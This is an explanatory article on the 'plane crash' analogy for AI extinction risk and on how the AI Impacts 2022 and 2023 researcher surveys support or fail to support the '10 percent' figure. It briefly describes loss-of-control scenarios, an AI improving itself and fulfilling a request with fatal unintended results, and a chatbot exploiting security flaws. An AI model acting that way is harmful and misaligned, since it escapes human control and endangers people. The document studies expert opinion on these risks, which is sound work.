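# The plane-crash analogy for AI risk and the researcher survey behind it

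## Where did the plane-crash analogy come from?

People worried about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the plane-crash analogy to explain them to a general audience. In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked audiences whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. They took the figures from a 2022 survey of researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey.

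Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Raskin. Many people knew them from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that they began turning to AI in January 2023, when people inside AI laboratories called them both. (The center's own history, *The AI Dilemma*, dates this contact to the spring.) They turned the callers' worries into a set of slides. According to the podcast notes, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they showed these to heads of institutions and major media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

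### The talk of 9 March 2023

The recorded version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), comes from an event in San Francisco. The video's description presents the event as a private gathering of "leading technologists and decision-makers" with influence over large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Steve Wozniak of Apple introduced the speakers. At the time, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4.

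In the transcript of the talk by Harris and Raskin, the plane analogy comes up within minutes. Harris first compares himself to someone who gets a call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944, asking for outside help because a world-changing technology is being released in a dangerous way. To explain his concern about AI, he cites a statistic that he says surprised him: half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 percent or greater chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI." After repeating the statistic, he asks the audience to imagine that half of a plane's engineers say "there's a 10% chance that everybody goes down," and asks whether they would get on.

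Without waiting for an answer, he continues, "We are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane," and blames three rules of technology: a new technology creates new responsibilities, a technology that confers power starts a race, and a race without coordination ends in tragedy. His question treated boarding as the listener's free choice, but he now describes someone else putting people on the plane, and the listener may already be aboard.

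Harris and Raskin wanted the plane analogy to support a fairly moderate conclusion. Harris said the issue was whether companies were releasing the new models responsibly, the podcast notes call for moving "at the speed of getting it right," and the video's description encourages viewers to ask their political representatives for hearings. Taken literally, the analogy supports a stronger conclusion, because people told that a plane had a 10 percent chance of crashing would refuse to board. The charitable reading is that the passengers want an inspection before takeoff, which is close to what the two men later asked for elsewhere.

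The statistic also doesn't match the rest of the talk. A little later, Harris told the audience that the subject was not "the AGI apocalypse." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Raskin explained the phrase as a scenario in which an AI becomes smarter than people across many fields, begins to improve itself, and then fulfills some request in a way nobody intended, with fatal results. He called this a significant and real concern and set it aside, though it is more or less the extinction through loss of control that Harris's statistic is about. The examples that follow are much more immediate, including a chatbot that finds and exploits security flaws and a program that works out people's postures from wifi signals. Even if all of them are accurate, they don't show whether 10 percent is a sensible figure for extinction.

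### The same plane on television and in the *Times*

Harris and Raskin repeated the comparison on *NBC Nightly News*, this time with Raskin speaking the line. The date, 22 March, is inferred from Hummel (2023), who wrote in *The Unregulated Dangers of A.I* on the Friday of that week that the program had aired on Wednesday. According to a transcript posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, the presenter, Lester Holt, introduced the survey himself, saying that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction." He asked Raskin for his own view. "I don't know!" Raskin replied, and Holt said he found that scary. Raskin then made the plane comparison, and Holt answered, "Leave me at the gate!"

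The analogy serves a better purpose in this exchange than it did in San Francisco. Raskin had just declined to give his own estimate. He argued that a passenger can decide to stay off the plane without working out which engineers are right, because serious disagreement among the builders is reason enough. His argument is about how to act when experts differ, so it still holds if the percentage is somewhat wrong.

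Two days later, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), a guest essay in *The New York Times*, opened with the plane analogy. It was written for a far larger public than the talk, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also brought the readers of his book *Sapiens*. The essay described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies," which was a rather grand description of people who had published papers at two machine-learning conferences. It also widened the outcome to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Technology companies, the three wrote, are in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane." They made their demand clearer than the talk had by comparing AI with other industries. Drug companies must pass safety checks before they sell a medicine, and biotech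 laboratories may not release new viruses to impress shareholders. They wanted AI held to that kind of rule, and their first step was to "buy time."

So within about two weeks the public had three descriptions of what researchers fear: extinction from loss of control, an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts had asked about catastrophe in several ways, and the three descriptions follow different questions. The plane analogy stayed nearly the same. Each version turned the survey's "10 percent or more" into a flat 10 percent chance of a crash, which slightly understates the risk in the original claim. No version said what the other half of the engineers thought.

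### What stands for what

An analogy works by matching parts. Harris, Raskin and Harari matched some of them openly and left the listener to fill in the rest.

| Part | Counterpart in AI | How far the speakers specified it |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | Advanced AI | Only by implication. The survey concerned future systems; the boarding concerns products on sale in 2023 |
| Engineers | AI researchers who answered the survey | Stated every time |
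| The other engineers | Researchers who gave lower figures | Never mentioned |
| Passengers | "You," then "people," then "all of humanity" | Stated, but the group grows |
| Crash | Extinction, or something comparably bad | Stated, in varying words |
| Pilots | Whoever steers AI's development | Never mentioned; companies appear only as the ones who put people on board |
| Gate | Refusing AI, or delaying it | Holt supplied the word; nobody described life on the ground |
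| Destination | The benefits of AI | Discussed elsewhere in the talk and essay, absent from the plane |

Listeners fill the blanks with assumptions from ordinary air travel, without noticing. An ordinary passenger who refuses to board can take a later flight, loses an afternoon, and doesn't affect anyone else's journey. Harris and Raskin didn't say any of this was true of AI, and their remark about rapidly boarding people counts against it. But these assumptions are what make the question "would you get on?" persuasive.

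The analogy's most surprising omission is the plane's destination, the benefits of AI, since both men spoke warmly about what AI could do. Raskin was using AI to try to decode animal communication. They addressed the benefits separately in the *Times*, where they and Harari wrote that the height of a "skyscraper of benefits" does not matter "if the foundation collapses."

### Older planes

Climate scientists used the analogy before it was applied to AI. In September 2017, Veerabhadran Ramanathan of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography used it to explain a study that put the chance of the worst warming at 5 percent or less. Monroe (2017), in *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats*, quotes him as warning that people may dismiss 5 percent as small, when a plane with those odds would crash one time in 20. Ramanathan added that we would never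 board that plane ourselves, but we are willing to send our children and grandchildren on it. An undated piece on the environmental news site Grist, *This quote from Bertrand Russell just caught my eye*, describes a mechanic who is 95 percent sure that the engines will not fail.

Nobody seems to have applied the plane analogy to AI in print before March 2023, though the comparison is simple enough that an earlier use may well exist. Harris and Raskin added a poll of the plane's builders. Ramanathan's 5 percent came from an analysis of climate models, and the Grist version has only one mechanic. In the AI version, the danger is judged by how many of the builders are worried, so the strength of the analogy depends on who those builders are and exactly what they said. Ramanathan also made a point that the AI version only hints at, which is that the people who decide about the flight may not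 be the ones who take it.

### Medians, doom and catastrophe

Checking the figures requires knowing the difference between a median and a mean. Suppose five engineers put the chance of a crash at 1, 2, 10, 15 and 72 percent. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are in order, here 10 percent. The *mean* is the ordinary average. The answers add up to 100, so the mean of the five is 20 percent. If the highest answer were 22 percent instead of 72, the mean would drop to 10 percent and the median would not change.

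"Half the engineers say 10 percent or more" is a claim about a median, which doesn't show how widely the answers vary. The median can also be far from the mean. AI Impacts repeated its survey on a larger scale in 2023, and 1,321 researchers answered a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. A speaker could honestly use the same answers to describe a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing or one with a chance of about one in six.

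Philosophers and AI safety researchers often speak of an *existential catastrophe*, which is broader than extinction. Carlsmith's *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* describes existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy "the entire future" and everything the human species might do with it. That includes extinction, but also a future in which people survive and permanently lose any say over what happens to them, which is roughly what AI Impacts meant by disempowerment. The plane-crash analogy has no equivalent of this second outcome, since the passengers either die or land.

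*P(doom)* is an informal name for one person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Estimates run from practically zero to 99 percent, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They may vary partly because people define "doom" differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out.

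Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismisses all such figures as "a hunch with a percent sign." She notes that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on more than a century of aviation safety data. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no base rate, meaning no record of how often the event has happened in comparable cases. This is a fair complaint about the analogy, which makes a summary of opinions sound like an aviation statistic. It weakens Raskin's point on NBC less, because a traveler without crash records would probably still hesitate if many engineers were uneasy about the plane.

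### From a survey to Geoffrey Hinton

The analogy spread quickly. The Center for Humane Technology counts 3.6 million views of the talk. A reader of the NBC transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum found the plane "pretty helpful for communicating" and expected to use it. A blog post, *On the hazards of artificial intelligence* (2023), reprinted the opening of the *Times* essay three days after it appeared. By 8 May, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) had repeated the analogy but attributed the figure to AI researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to," wrongly implying that the two men had questioned the researchers themselves.

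By 2026 many writers had dropped the survey from the analogy. In January a newsletter, *What Are the Odds?* (2026), reported that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and asked whether readers would board a plane with a one-in-five chance of crashing. The version in *The rhetoric of ruin* (2026), from July, leaves out both the number and the engineers. In it, an airline's chief executive tells passengers already in their seats that the company cannot estimate the odds but its profits depend on the trip.

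The version most closely tied to the news came in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that there is a one-in-ten chance "the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe," and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. This analogy is more careful than the original in one respect, because it separates the aircraft people are sitting in from the one the warning is about, whereas Harris had not separated today's chatbots from future systems. Later that month, a reader's letter, The Salt Lake Tribune's *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), opened by offering a ticket on a plane with a "10%-plus chance" of crashing.

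On 30 November BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, tied the plane to Hinton again. A stewardess now delivers the warning, and the author would get off at once. He took the bottom of Hinton's range for his plane, where the January newsletter had taken the top. Neither plane has room for the time limit on Hinton's estimate, which covers the next three decades according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*

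Citing a famous researcher instead of a survey has one advantage, because reporters can ask him what he means by doom and over what period. But the writer now chooses the engineer. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers any p(doom) a wild guess and AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust," as Axios quotes him, and passengers would readily board a plane with him as its engineer. AI Impacts had chosen its respondents by where they published, regardless of their views on extinction. In the original analogy, half the engineers were worried and half were less so. The Hinton versions leave out the less worried half, so the passenger can't know about them.

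## Did the 2022 survey say what the talk said it did?

The 2022 survey mostly supports the talk's claim, though the talk used the most alarming of three results. AI Impacts asked respondents about catastrophe in three differently worded questions. Harris said that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance of extinction from our inability to control AI, and the answers to one question support that fairly well. The median answer to each of the other two was 5 percent.

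### Who the engineers were

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated a 2016 survey that the group had helped run, using nearly all the same questions and recruiting from the same two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts listed everyone who had published at either conference in 2021, randomly split the names with another team that was running its own survey, and emailed everyone on its share of the list whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. By the time the survey closed on 3 August 2022, 738 of them (17 percent) had replied, though some answered only part of it.

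These people became the engineers in the analogy. They qualified for the survey by publishing a paper, so they could be students or professors as well as company staff, and a NeurIPS paper may have nothing to do with large chatbots. AI Impacts asked whether people worked in industry, academia or elsewhere, but didn't select anyone on that basis.

Nobody answered every question, because the survey software showed each respondent a random selection. The exported questionnaire fills 42 pages, but AI Impacts estimated that a typical person would need only about 15 minutes. On the first page, AI Impacts warned of "substantial uncertainties" and asked respondents for their "current best guesses." They were guessing about machines that didn't exist yet, whereas an engineer who gives odds on a plane has presumably looked at it.

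### Three ways of asking

The *outcomes question*, the oldest of the three, depends on the definition of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them, and to ignore jobs like jury service that are meant to be done by humans. The respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059.

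For the outcomes question, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and predict its overall long-run effect on humanity. They divided 100 percent among five possibilities: "extremely good" (such as a rapid increase in human flourishing), good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 14 percent. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 25 percent gave it no chance.

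Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the levels of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect." One respondent might count a permanent dictatorship as "extremely bad," while another might reserve that category for everyone dying. So she added two questions that specified the catastrophe.

The first, the *general extinction question*, reads, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." For the *control question*, AI Impacts replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and kept the rest. Neither question has a time limit. Only some respondents got an extinction question, and each of them got just one of the two.

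The number of answers to each question comes from a later peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

| Question | What respondents assume | Catastrophe | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | HLMI will exist | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| General extinction | Nothing | Extinction or similar disempowerment, caused by AI advances | 149 | 5% | Under half |
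| Control | Nothing | Extinction or similar disempowerment, caused by inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | About half |

In one respect, the outcomes question fits the plane analogy best. A passenger wants to know how dangerous the flight is if the plane takes off, and the outcomes question is similarly about what happens if someone builds HLMI. People answering the extinction questions also had to allow for the chance that nobody ever builds an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Someone who saw an 80 percent chance of such an AI being built, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it was, should have answered those questions with 8 percent.

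The outcomes question also defines catastrophe more loosely, so one would expect it to get the highest numbers, but it didn't. Respondents do not seem to have worked out their answers very precisely, so a difference between 5 and 10 percent deserves little weight.

### How a median became "half of AI researchers"

AI Impacts published a median of 10 percent for the control question, and Harris restated this as a claim about half of all researchers. Leaving aside who counts as a researcher, the arithmetic is correct, because a median of 10 percent means that at least half of the answers were 10 percent or higher.

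At least half of the answers are also 10 percent or lower. A speaker with the opposite aim could truthfully have told the same audience that half of the engineers put the chance of a crash at 10 percent or less. Both statements can be true because people tend to guess round numbers, and everyone who answered exactly 10 counts in both halves.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who fact-checked the claim in the spring of 2023, put the number of people in the worried half at 81. Nirit Weiss-Blatt repeated the figure that April in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Since 81 is exactly half of 162, it seems to have been calculated from the median rather than counted from the answers.

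A count of 81 people who said 10 percent or more is probably slightly too low. The median of 162 answers is normally halfway between the 81st and 82nd from the bottom. If only 81 people had said 10 percent or more, the 81st answer would be below 10, and the median could be 10 only if the 82nd were above 10 by the same amount, such as 8 followed by 12. It is much more likely that both were exactly 10, which would mean at least 82 people said 10 percent or more. The extra person makes no real difference, but it does matter that 62 of the 162 said 20 percent or higher, so the plane's flat 10 percent is lower than the risk many of the worried respondents estimated.

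A sample of 162 is small but large enough to support the word "about." For a share near one half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or roughly 0.039, and the usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 8 percentage points. If the software had sent the control question to a different 162 respondents, the share answering 10 percent or more would probably have been between 42 and 58 percent. The outcomes question had 559 answers, so its margin is about 4 points, giving a range of 44 to 52 percent. These margins account only for chance in who saw which question, and not for the researchers who never replied.

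### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

The results of the two extinction questions don't fit together. If humans lose control of an advanced AI and go extinct as a result, then advances in AI have caused human extinction. The reverse isn't always true, because somebody could keep perfect control of an AI and use it to design a plague. Every scenario that counts for the control question therefore counts for the general question too:

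P(catastrophe from failure to control AI) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI)

Yet the median answer was 10 percent for the narrower risk and 5 percent for the broader risk that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. AI Impacts offers two possible explanations for the discrepancy.

One possible explanation is chance. The software assigned people at random, and the group that got the control question may have been slightly more worried. Grace, who called the result "weirdly more," noted that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. This makes chance more plausible than it first appears. People who guess tend to write 5 or 10 and rarely 7, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a group is only slightly more worried. Suppose 49 of 100 people say 10 percent or more and the other 51 say 5 percent or less, with many of them answering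 exactly 5. The median is 5. If two people change their answers from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10, although opinion has hardly changed. With groups as small as these, the shares answering 10 percent or more would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The other possibility is the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a politically active woman and found that many thought her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Humans losing control of a machine is the plot of many films, while "future AI advances" doesn't bring any particular story to mind.

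AI Impacts put both questions to larger groups in 2023, and the narrower one, on control, again got higher answers, with the same medians of 5 and 10 percent. According to Grace and colleagues, 47 percent of 1,321 people gave at least a 10 percent chance on the general question, against 51 percent of 661 on the narrower one. Chance alone could just about produce a 4-point gap between groups of that size. It is less likely to explain a gap in the same direction in both surveys, so the wording probably has some effect. The effect may be small, since 47 and 51 percent are close even though one median is double the other.

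Grammar may also be part of the explanation. A hurried reader might think the control question asks how likely humans are to lose control of AI, or how likely extinction is once they have lost it. Either could reasonably get a higher number than the event AI Impacts had in mind. The group tries to catch such misreadings by having test respondents think aloud as they answer, as Grace explains in its October 2025 *FAQ*. But the misreading can't be ruled out from the published numbers, and wording did affect answers elsewhere in the survey. Respondents' combined forecast for HLMI was 29 years when AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and 46 years when it asked for the probability within a given number of years.

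The order of the questions may also have influenced answers to both extinction questions. In the exported questionnaire, they come near the end, after pages on AI safety. One of those pages quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares a powerful AI to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas, because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Some respondents may have read that a few minutes before giving their odds of extinction. The effect was probably not large, since the outcomes question comes earlier, in the third of seven parts, and 48 percent of respondents still answered 10 percent or more.

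The 2022 survey supports "the median researcher says 10 percent" on only one question in three. "About half say at least 10 percent" is more reliable. The share was 48 percent on the outcomes question, about half on the control question, and 47 percent when AI Impacts repeated the general question in 2023. Harris and Raskin used the more reliable wording.

### Checking the quotations

In the talk, Harris kept the phrase about our inability to control AI, which most later versions dropped, so his number and his description come from the same question. But he left out the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." A respondent who expected people to survive with machines permanently in charge would have counted that outcome toward the 10 percent, and nobody can separate those answers from the ones about extinction.

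Grace has become more cautious about this. In 2022 she took the high answers to the new questions as a sign that respondents to the outcomes question had not been "just catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes." In the *FAQ* she writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote comments about other kinds of disaster, and she warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary. The omission therefore matters if the claim is that everyone dies, as in the plane analogy, but it matters less for the decision to board, since most people would also refuse a flight that might strand them for life in a place where they had no say over anything.

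The missing time limit is a bigger problem for the analogy. A flight is over in hours, and a passenger who boards will certainly be on it if it crashes. AI Impacts set no deadline on the control question, so a respondent could have been thinking of the 22nd century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, a 10 percent risk comes to about 1 in 950 per year. That is still alarming for a whole species, but it is different from a 10 percent chance of dying within hours. Harris never mentioned a date, so he didn't misquote anyone, but the plane analogy implies a deadline. The respondents' forecast of HLMI by about 2059 suggests that many were thinking of this century, but the control question doesn't refer to HLMI, so this is only a guess.

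Finally, "half of AI researchers" should have been "half of the 162 researchers who answered." Speakers often shorten poll results this way, which is fair if the sample is representative.

When Harris promoted the video on Twitter in April 2023, he posted a picture of a crashed airplane. Techdirt quotes the accompanying message: "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES." This is the least accurate of his versions. It leaves out loss of control and disempowerment, and it changes "10 percent or greater" to 10 percent.

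In their *New York Times* essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin restored the words about disempowerment, but they described the danger as coming from "future A.I. systems" and did not mention control. This wording matches the general extinction question, for which the median was 5 percent. The 10 percent figure comes from the question about control.

When AI Impacts asked 149 people about the chance of catastrophe from AI in general, the median answer was 5 percent, so at most 74 of them, fewer than half, can have answered 10 percent or more. The essay's claim could still be defended as what the respondents should have believed if they were consistent. If half of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI, they ought to see at least that much from AI in general. Going by the 2023 repeat, the true share was probably in the high forties, so a reader of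 the *Times* came away with roughly the right idea.

The description of the respondents is less accurate. The essay's opening, which Lohre reposted in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*, gives the number of people asked as "over 700" and reports what "half of those surveyed" thought. AI Impacts asked more than 4,000 people to take part, about 700 replied, and 162 answered the question with the 10 percent median. A reader would conclude that some 350 experts had given the warning, when the number was closer to 80. The essay also describes conference authors as the people behind the leading AI companies. This exaggeration matters more than the one about numbers, because the plane analogy is persuasive when the people giving the warning are thought to have built what they are warning about.

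Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, used the figure in *TIME* in April 2023 without the plane analogy. He drew a comparison with *Don't Look Up*, a film about a society that ignores an approaching comet. Futurism quotes his claim that half the researchers in the field "give AI at least ten percent chance of causing human extinction." As in the *Times* essay, the number comes from the control question but is applied to AI in general. Tegmark's version also leaves out disempowerment and keeps little of the original wording beyond "at least ten percent."

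Lester Holt's introduction, in the NBC transcript, was the most accurate of the five. His "nearly half" is the 48 percent from the outcomes question. "Extremely bad" is AI Impacts' own label, with extinction as an example, and "eventually" is a reasonable translation of "in the long run." The question had 559 answers, so 48 percent is about 268 people, more than three times Mitchell's 81. Holt left out the assumption that HLMI exists. This matters because viewers had just heard about ChatGPT and might have thought the researchers were judging that.

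Raskin then undid some of this care. In his version of the plane analogy, half of the engineers say the plane might crash "and kill everyone." Within a few seconds, "nearly half" had become half, which is a trivial change, and an extremely bad outcome had become the death of everyone on board, which is the change Grace warns about.

### Mitchell's objection and Grace's reply

Mitchell objected to generalizing from 81 people to half of the world's AI researchers. Weiss-Blatt went further, calling the claim false and pointing out that only about a fifth of the 738 respondents had answered either extinction question and that some of the 81 were students. She wanted the *Times* and *TIME* to print corrections.

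It would have been reasonable for the *Times* to run a correction, given how it described the respondents. But "false" is too strong. The best reason to doubt the claim is that the 162 respondents may not resemble the rest of the field, rather than that there were so few of them. Every poll draws conclusions about people it didn't reach, and a random sample of 162 AI researchers would estimate the share to within 8 points, whether the field had 5,000 members or 500,000. If the sample was biased, a larger one with the same bias would be no better.

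Weiss-Blatt also argued that the survey's absence from peer-reviewed journals was "not a coincidence." The absence was fair to point out in 2023, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had already published the very similar 2016 survey, has since published the 2022 results together with those from 2023. She also complained that the wording is vague, with no timeframe and no definition of "disempowerment." That complaint is still correct, because peer review didn't change the questions.

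In the *FAQ*, Grace replies to the complaint about small numbers. The software showed some questions to only a fraction of the respondents, and critics assumed that the rest had skipped them. In 2023, on average, 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Dividing 162 by all 4,271 invitations to get a "response rate" of 4 percent involves the same mistake. Because the software chose at random who saw each question, the smaller group should have the same range of opinions as the full set of respondents, apart from chance differences.

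This answers the charge of skipping, but another part of Grace's reply is true only of the 2023 survey. She writes that nearly everyone who took part, "thousands of people" in all, answered some version of both kinds of question about extinction. In 2022, the two extinction questions received 311 answers between them, equal to 42 percent of the 738 respondents, and about three quarters of respondents answered the outcomes question. The talk and the *Times* essay relied on the 2022 survey and came before the 2023 one existed.

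Grace draws a more modest conclusion from the surveys than the one Harris gave his audience. She infers that the typical researcher puts the overall risk at 5 percent or more, because some respondents gave a median of 5 percent for catastrophe at any time, and others gave at least that for a narrower version of the same event. She doesn't rely on the 10 percent median. When a podcast host asked her whether such inconsistent answers deserved any attention, she replied that "things can be very noisy, and still some good evidence" if one averages them. Weiss-Blatt quoted this as an admission of weakness. Grace's position is reasonable if the claim is that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it is a poor basis for choosing between 5 and 10 percent.

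### What nobody quoted

The speakers left out that respondents, on average, considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The mean probabilities were 50 percent for good outcomes, including 24 percent for extremely good ones, and 31 percent for bad outcomes. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for an extremely bad one. In the plane analogy, an engineer with these views would tell the passengers that the plane might crash but might also take them somewhere far better than where they live now.

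Harris and Raskin also left out that 69 percent of the researchers surveyed in 2022 said society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, up from 49 percent in 2016. Citing this would have helped them, since it is much closer to what they were asking for than a refusal to fly is. The answers about Russell's argument are more mixed. While 58 percent called the problem he describes very important or among the most important in the field, only 27 percent thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 40 percent thought it was less valuable. Many respondents apparently believed that the danger was real and that there was still time to address it.

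The analogy fits worst with the researchers' answers to a question about the public. AI Impacts asked them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022, 48 percent answered "to a large extent" and another 11 percent "almost entirely." Only 17 percent chose "not much" or "hardly at all." Researchers can hold this view and still fear a catastrophe, if they think the public worries about the wrong things. But the analogy presents them as engineers trying to warn the passengers, and most of them thought the public's concerns came largely from misunderstanding AI research.

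## Do the answers represent AI researchers?

The answers are good evidence that a large minority of machine-learning researchers, perhaps half, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. We can't tell whether it is half, because most of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't reply. Critics have raised several objections to the sample, the weakest of which is also the most widely repeated.

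### "Only 4 percent answered"

The 4 percent comes from dividing the 162 answers to the control question by the 4,271 people AI Impacts emailed. This is a mistake, because the software showed that question to only a random selection of respondents. If all 4,271 people had taken part and answered every question they were shown, and the software had shown the control question to 22 percent of them (the share of real respondents who answered it), the same division would give a "response rate" of 22 percent, even though nobody had refused the survey.

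A survey's answers can be unrepresentative if people decide for themselves whether to take part, because that decision may depend on their views. The relevant figure here is therefore the response rate, which was 17 percent.

### What 17 percent can and cannot show

*Non-response bias* is the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. About 17 percent of the researchers contacted replied, and 48 percent of respondents to the outcomes question gave an extremely bad result at least a 10 percent chance. Assuming the 48 percent figure holds for everyone who replied, the share among everyone contacted could be as low as 8 percent (0.48 × 0.17), if all the others would have given lower figures, or as high as 91 percent (8 + 83), if they would all have said 10 percent or more.

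Nobody believes either extreme, but the response rate alone doesn't rule out anything in between. Sending more invitations wouldn't narrow the range if the same kinds of people ignored them. If the true share were 30 percent, about 26 percent of the people who didn't reply would hold this view, compared with 48 percent of respondents. That would be a big difference between the two groups, but not an absurd one.

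*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defends the response rate as normal, citing a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26 percent and lower rates for surveys with long invitation lists. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI Impacts ran the survey badly. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so the case for this one depends on evidence about who replied. Most of that evidence comes from the 2023 survey.

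### The 2023 survey

For the repeat, AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published in at least one of these venues in 2022, or 92 percent of the names it collected. Of those addresses, 1,607 didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15 percent) answered at least one question.

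The 2023 survey is a better test than the 2022 survey of whether the answers represent AI researchers, because AI Impacts looked up a sample of the people who hadn't replied and far fewer respondents gave up partway through. It was also nearly four times as large, but its response rate was slightly lower, so size alone doesn't make it a better guide to the field.

Respondents got the outcomes question and one of three extinction questions. Two of these, the general extinction question and the control question, were from 2022. The third was new and added "within the next 100 years" to the general question.

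| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General extinction, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Only the control question still supports "half of the engineers." On the outcomes question, the share answering 10 percent or more fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 percent to 9 percent. Answers to the two older extinction questions barely changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, gives 2022 means of 15.7 percent for the general question and 20.5 percent for the control question. It is unclear why one set of answers fell and the other didn't. The format of the outcomes question may contribute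 to its low mean, because respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes and could only give catastrophe a higher probability by giving another outcome a lower one.

The 100-year version of the question includes a deadline, which the 2022 questions lacked. Adding it lowered the mean by less than two points and left the median at 5 percent. Most respondents who feared a catastrophe apparently expected it within a century, if it came at all, though a century is still much longer than the flight in the analogy.

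Other answers make the respondents sound less alarmed than engineers warning passengers to get off a plane. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, although 48 percent of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. AI Impacts also asked 675 people which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, including only 5 percent who chose "much slower," while 38 percent chose faster progress and 27 percent chose the current speed. But 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

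### Who knew what the survey was about?

Worried researchers might have been keener to take the survey if they had known it was about extinction. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 email gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

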